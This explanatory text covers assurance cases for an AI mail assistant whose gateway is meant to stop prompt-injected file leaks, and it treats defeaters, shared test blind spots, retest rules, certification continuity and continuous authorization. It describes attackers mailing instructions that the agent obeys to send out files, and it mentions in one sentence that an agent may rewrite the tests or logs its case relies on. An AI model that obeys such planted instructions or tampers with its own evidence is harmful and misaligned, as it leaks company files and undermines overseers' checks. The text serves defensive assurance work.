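The company now has a written rule, a working gateway, results from several kinds of test and some data from daily use, but the board still wants to know whether the gateway prevents leaks. The company can't answer by adding the results together, because each one concerns a different claim and depends on different assumptions. Safety engineers handle this problem by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

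### The parts of an assurance case

UK regulators have required such cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Railways, aviation and nuclear power use them too, usually under the name "safety case". The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets out the structure and terms. A case has five main ingredients:

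- *Claim*: what the system does or doesn't do, with limits such as a version and a period.
- *Argument*: why the evidence supports the claim.
- *Evidence*: test reports, records, designs and other things a reader can inspect.
- *Assumptions*: what has to be true for the argument to work.
- *Reasons for doubt*: known gaps in any of the other four.

Each item of evidence also needs its own scope, uncertainty and assumptions. For a test of the gateway, the scope might be one version and four routes, the uncertainty might be a margin of error, and the assumption might be that the mail provider's records are complete.

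Many engineers draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim goes at the top, and lines lead down through the reasoning to smaller claims and then to the evidence. The diagram makes it easy to spot a claim with no evidence under it, but it doesn't prove anything by itself.

Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, and Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, specifies a record that links evidence about a whole agent system to the decision to deploy it. Srivastava notes that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, writes that traditional cases are hard to apply to agents because such cases assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence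 and changes that people manage. But an agent may rewrite the tests or logs that its case relies on.

### A case for the mail assistant

Suppose the company makes this claim: until 31 March 2027, the gateway will prevent at least 90% of the leaks that outside attackers would otherwise cause through the mail assistant. The claim has these limits:

- *Agent*: version 4.2 of the assistant, with the model version and settings used in the tests.
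- *Tools*: reading mail, opening files in three approved folders, and sending files by mail, calendar invitation, public link or web form.
- *Attacker*: someone outside the company who can email staff and knows the gateway's rules and approved list, but has no employee's password.
- *Harm*: a company file reaches somebody who isn't entitled to it.

The limits leave out leaks through stolen passwords and the agent's own mistakes, such as sending one customer's contract to another.

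The argument takes the six claims in order. If the rule is right, the gateway enforces it on every route, and neither known attacks nor skilled attackers get past it, then most attacks should fail. If real attacks also resemble the tests, leaks should fall by a similar share. The table gives one invented piece of evidence for each claim. The last column uses Srivastava's terms, in which "supported" applies only to the conditions tested and "unresolved" means the evidence is inadequate.

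| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement is stated | A written rule; two testers reached the same verdict on 30 sample files | The samples included no address that forwards mail | Supported |
| The control is built | The gateway blocked 40 dummy files to unlisted addresses; all 40 left with it off | The test used one office's settings | Supported |
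| It checks the relevant actions | A replay of every known route, compared with the operating system's record | The list of routes may be incomplete | Supported |
| It stops known attacks | The agent obeyed 88 recorded mails and the gateway blocked all 88 files | Engineers had used the same mails to fix the gateway | Supported |
| It stops attackers who adapt | Testers got a file out in 40 tasks with the gateway off and in none with it on | They had two weeks and no supplier's account | Supported |
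| Less harm occurs in the field | An early random trial recorded two leaks without blocking and none with it | There were only two leaks | **Unresolved: the weakest link** |

For claims about rates, Srivastava has evaluators set the highest acceptable rate before the test, then compare it with the upper confidence bound on the measured rate. With no successes in 40 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound is about 7%, which is below the company's 10% limit. If the company had promised to stop 95%, it would have needed 59 tasks without a success, so the fifth claim would also be unresolved.

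The field trial can't support the sixth claim, because even if the gateway did nothing and the two groups were the same size, both leaks would fall in the group without blocking one time in four. More tests of the gateway's address rules wouldn't change this. The company can collect field data for longer, which might take decades for rare leaks, or make a smaller claim than the board asked for. The evidence does support the claim that informed attackers fail in at least 90% of test tasks in which they would otherwise get a file out.

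### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

People who write a case to get a product approved tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of the people involved had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that the format encourages this confirmation bias because the writer sets out to show that the system is safe.

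Defenders of assurance cases reply that reviewers should try to defeat the case. ISO/IEC/IEEE recommends countering unconscious bias by presenting as much uncertainty as possible, and Dykstra wants independent reviewers to attempt to invalidate claims. Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about describing and managing them. A reviewer of the mail assistant's case could look for three kinds:

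- *Evidence against the claim*: a customer has received a price list that the assistant shouldn't have sent.
- *A fault in the evidence*: the mail provider's log was switched off for part of the test, so a leak could have gone unnoticed.
- *A gap in the argument*: the testers had no supplier's account, so their failure says little about attackers who have one.

When reviewers raise a doubt about a claim, the author has to resolve the doubt, narrow the claim or leave the doubt on record. Resolving nine of 12 doubts doesn't make the claim 75% certain, because one of the remaining three may be enough to invalidate it.

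The reply is good, but it depends on who does the searching. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has the same bias as the author, and even an honest reviewer can only raise doubts that come to mind. The company could pay an outside reviewer for each serious defeater they find and let them record objections that the author can't delete. The reviewer would then gain by finding faults, though this wouldn't remove the bias completely.

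### When three tests share a blind spot

The dummy files, the recorded mails and the adaptive test are less independent than they look if all three used the same copy of the assistant. That copy might lack an add-on that the sales team has installed and that uploads files to an outside service without going through the gateway. None of the tests could then have found this leak, however carefully the testers worked.

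Suppose each test has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the tests miss faults independently, all three miss one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of serious faults are in things the test copy lacks. Each test can still have the same overall miss rate of 20%, made up of those faults and one ninth of the others. But the chance that all three miss a fault becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

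If the company thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a serious fault, and a sound set-up always passes, the results would change its estimate as follows:

| Result | Remaining chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| One test passed | 7.9% |
| Three passed, with independent misses | 0.3% |
| Three passed, with the shared blind spot | 4.2% |
| Any number passed, with the shared blind spot | At least 4.1% |

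A single test on a salesperson's real set-up would be worth more than a hundred further tests on the copy.

In practice, nobody knows how strongly two tests' misses are related. Srivastava calculates an upper bound on how often two controls fail together, without assuming that their failures are independent. If one control fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they could fail together up to 10% of the time, compared with 2% if their failures were independent. The same calculation applies to two tests that might miss the same fault.

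An outside laboratory doesn't necessarily remove the blind spot. Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own method from those that apply independent methods. A laboratory that replays the company's mails on the company's test copy can catch carelessness or dishonesty, but it will also miss the add-on. Similarly, Dykstra argues that using one AI model to check another adds redundancy but not real independence if both have the same prompts, tools and data.

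### Which changes invalidate evidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE requires people to keep an assurance case up to date as the system, its surroundings or its use changes, and agents change often. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that approval of a stable classifier might remain justified for years, while an agent in a shifting market might need recertification within weeks.

Rerunning everything after each change would be wasteful. Srivastava's solution is to record, for every item of evidence, which parts of the system it depends on. A change then affects only the items that depend on the changed part. In a similar scheme, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) allows the reuse of evidence only if its record of dependencies is complete and none of them has changed. For the mail assistant, the rules might be:

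| Change | Evidence it undermines | Retest rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Both attack tests, because the agent may obey different instructions or find new ways to carry them out | Before release, rerun the recorded mails and the legitimate tasks with the gateway off and on; repeat the adaptive test within a month |
| New tool | Coverage and the adaptive test | Keep the tool off until a test shows that its actions pass the gateway; then give testers a week to get a file out with it |
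| New permission | The shared-drive test and any estimate of the possible harm | Send every kind of request to the newly opened folder and to one that should stay closed; check that an approved task needs the permission |
| New version of the agent host | Coverage and every test that ran through the old version | Rerun the blocking and coverage tests on each update; add the recorded mails if the host now handles tool calls differently |
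| New attack method | Both attack tests, even though the company has changed nothing | Try it within five working days with the gateway off and on; if a file gets out, stop automatic sending until engineers fix the gap |

The shared-drive test result still holds when the model is replaced, because the drive applies its permissions to every request. Deterministic controls therefore make a case less work to maintain.

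A small change can have a large effect. For example, a one-line patch to the gateway's address comparison could let lookalike domains through again. Yet in Srivastava's default table, a patch to a critical part triggers only human review, although companies may set stricter rules. Aviation has a better rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a tool needs requalification if a change affects how its outputs relate to the certification objectives, however small the change appears.

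It helps to write the retest rules before anyone is in a hurry to release an update. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI, with change control plans that manufacturers prepare in advance. For agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile that expires after a fixed period and lists the changes that void it, such as a more dangerous kind of action or the removal of a critical control.

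These rules work only if someone notices the change. A model's provider may update it without telling the company, or an employee may install an add-on. Dykstra therefore proposes measuring *invalidation latency*, the time between a change and the organisation's recognition that its evidence no longer applies. An auditor could, without warning, add a tool to a test copy of the assistant and time how long anyone takes to mark the coverage test as out of date.

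### How Common Criteria handles changed products

Common Criteria has dealt with this problem for many years. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the scheme's development board, describes three procedures:

- *Maintenance* is for minor changes. The developer analyses the effect of the change and tests it, and the certification authority reviews the analysis. If the authority agrees that the change is minor, the certificate also covers the new version. The product itself usually gets no new independent test.
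- *Re-evaluation* is for major changes. An independent laboratory evaluates the changed product, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.
- *Re-assessment* is for an unchanged product facing new attacks. The laboratory updates its analysis of the product's weaknesses and repeats attacks where necessary.

The rules have changed since then, and *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, cites a version from February 2024. The older rules already stated that a small change can have large effects and several minor changes can add up to a major one. In Japan, IPA's *Enhancing information security* tells developers who use maintenance repeatedly to compare the product with the version first certified as well as the previous one. The company likewise needs to compare its approved list with the list first approved as well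 as the previous one. Adding one supplier hardly matters, but after 200 additions the list may contain several help desks that forward files to strangers.

The scheme fits agents less well when the model changes. Under the 2021 rules, a change to software outside the certified product is probably minor if the interface stays the same. If the certificate covered only the gateway, a new model behind the same interface could count as a minor change, even though it might use the available tools in untested ways.

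The other difficulty is new attacks, since CCDB says that maintenance provides no assurance against attacks discovered after certification. Under the 2021 rules, it is up to the certificate holder to request a re-assessment. A good result extends the certificate by five years, according to a related document on certificate validity (CCDB, 2021). Five years may be reasonable for a smart card but too long for agents like the mail assistant, which hardly existed five years ago.

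### When the attacker waits

All these retests respond to a noticeable change, but an attacker can also wait until the tests are over before doing anything. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finite assessment, however long, can't on its own bound the harm from an adversary who becomes active only afterwards. For example, a thief who controls a supplier's mailbox could send ordinary invoices until the company approves the assistant, then start planting instructions.

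The company therefore has to keep monitoring the assistant after approving it and be able to withdraw that approval. If an attacker starts stealing five files a day, and the company detects this and stops the assistant within a day, it loses about five files. If nobody checks until a test six months later, it could lose about 900. Monitoring helps only if it can detect the theft.

Withdrawing approval need not mean switching the assistant off. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes an agent's authority depend on evidence that is valid now, so that the authority shrinks when evidence fails and can grow again when new evidence arrives. For the mail assistant, this might work as follows:

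1. While the evidence is valid, the assistant sends files to approved recipients by itself.
2. A new attack gets a dummy file past the gateway in a test. The company reduces the assistant to drafting messages that a person has to send.
3. The gateway checks the assistant's current authority at the moment of sending. It rejects a file that was approved before the reduction but is still waiting in a queue.
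4. Engineers fix the gap, the attack fails in a retest, and the company restores automatic sending.

The third step matters because an agent may prepare an action long before it takes effect. Shajari has tested the approach only with a simulated trading system, so it is unclear how well it would work for mail. The approach also can't recover files that have already gone. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could use them to keep the assistant switched to drafts.

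### Continuous testing or periodic certificates?

In *The times, they are a-changing* (1 December 2026), Liles presents a Cisco Talos proposal for continuous independent assurance of security products, with adaptive testing and repeatable evidence. Liles argues that AI agents are making attacks easier to develop, which leaves defenders less time to react. Talos has an interest in how such tests work because it is the threat research group of Cisco, a security vendor whose products they would cover. Liles leaves open what works and what it costs to sustain.

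Cost depends mostly on the kind of test. The shared-drive test costs almost nothing to run. If a two-week exercise with skilled attackers costs $40,000, running it every month would cost $480,000 a year. A large vendor could spread that cost over thousands of customers, but a small one might have to leave the market or test with less skilled attackers.

Periodic certification makes products easier to compare, because a laboratory can test 12 gateways with the same attacks in the same month. With continuous testing, a gateway tested later may face harder attacks that testers have devised since the earlier tests. Testers could reduce this problem with the mix of stable and changing tasks that Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest for benchmarks.

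Frequent verdicts are also less stable. Suppose a gateway lets through 2% of attacks, and passes a weekly test if no more than two of 100 independent attacks succeed. It would fail about one week in three by chance alone. Buyers can't switch products every time this happens. The tester could report an average over several months, but would then be slower to notice a real decline.

A certificate is easier to put in a contract, but its stability can be misleading, because an unchanged certificate may only mean that nobody has tested the product recently. Certificates can also delay repairs, since a vendor may hold back an update that would take the product outside its certified version.

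Srivastava points out that continuous assurance doesn't require running every test continuously. AIUC-1 already combines annual audits with quarterly technical tests. The company could likewise keep its nightly tests and yearly attack exercise, and also retest whenever a change on its list occurs. A certificate could then cover a named version for a year, provided it lists the changes that would end it sooner and customers can find out when one has happened.
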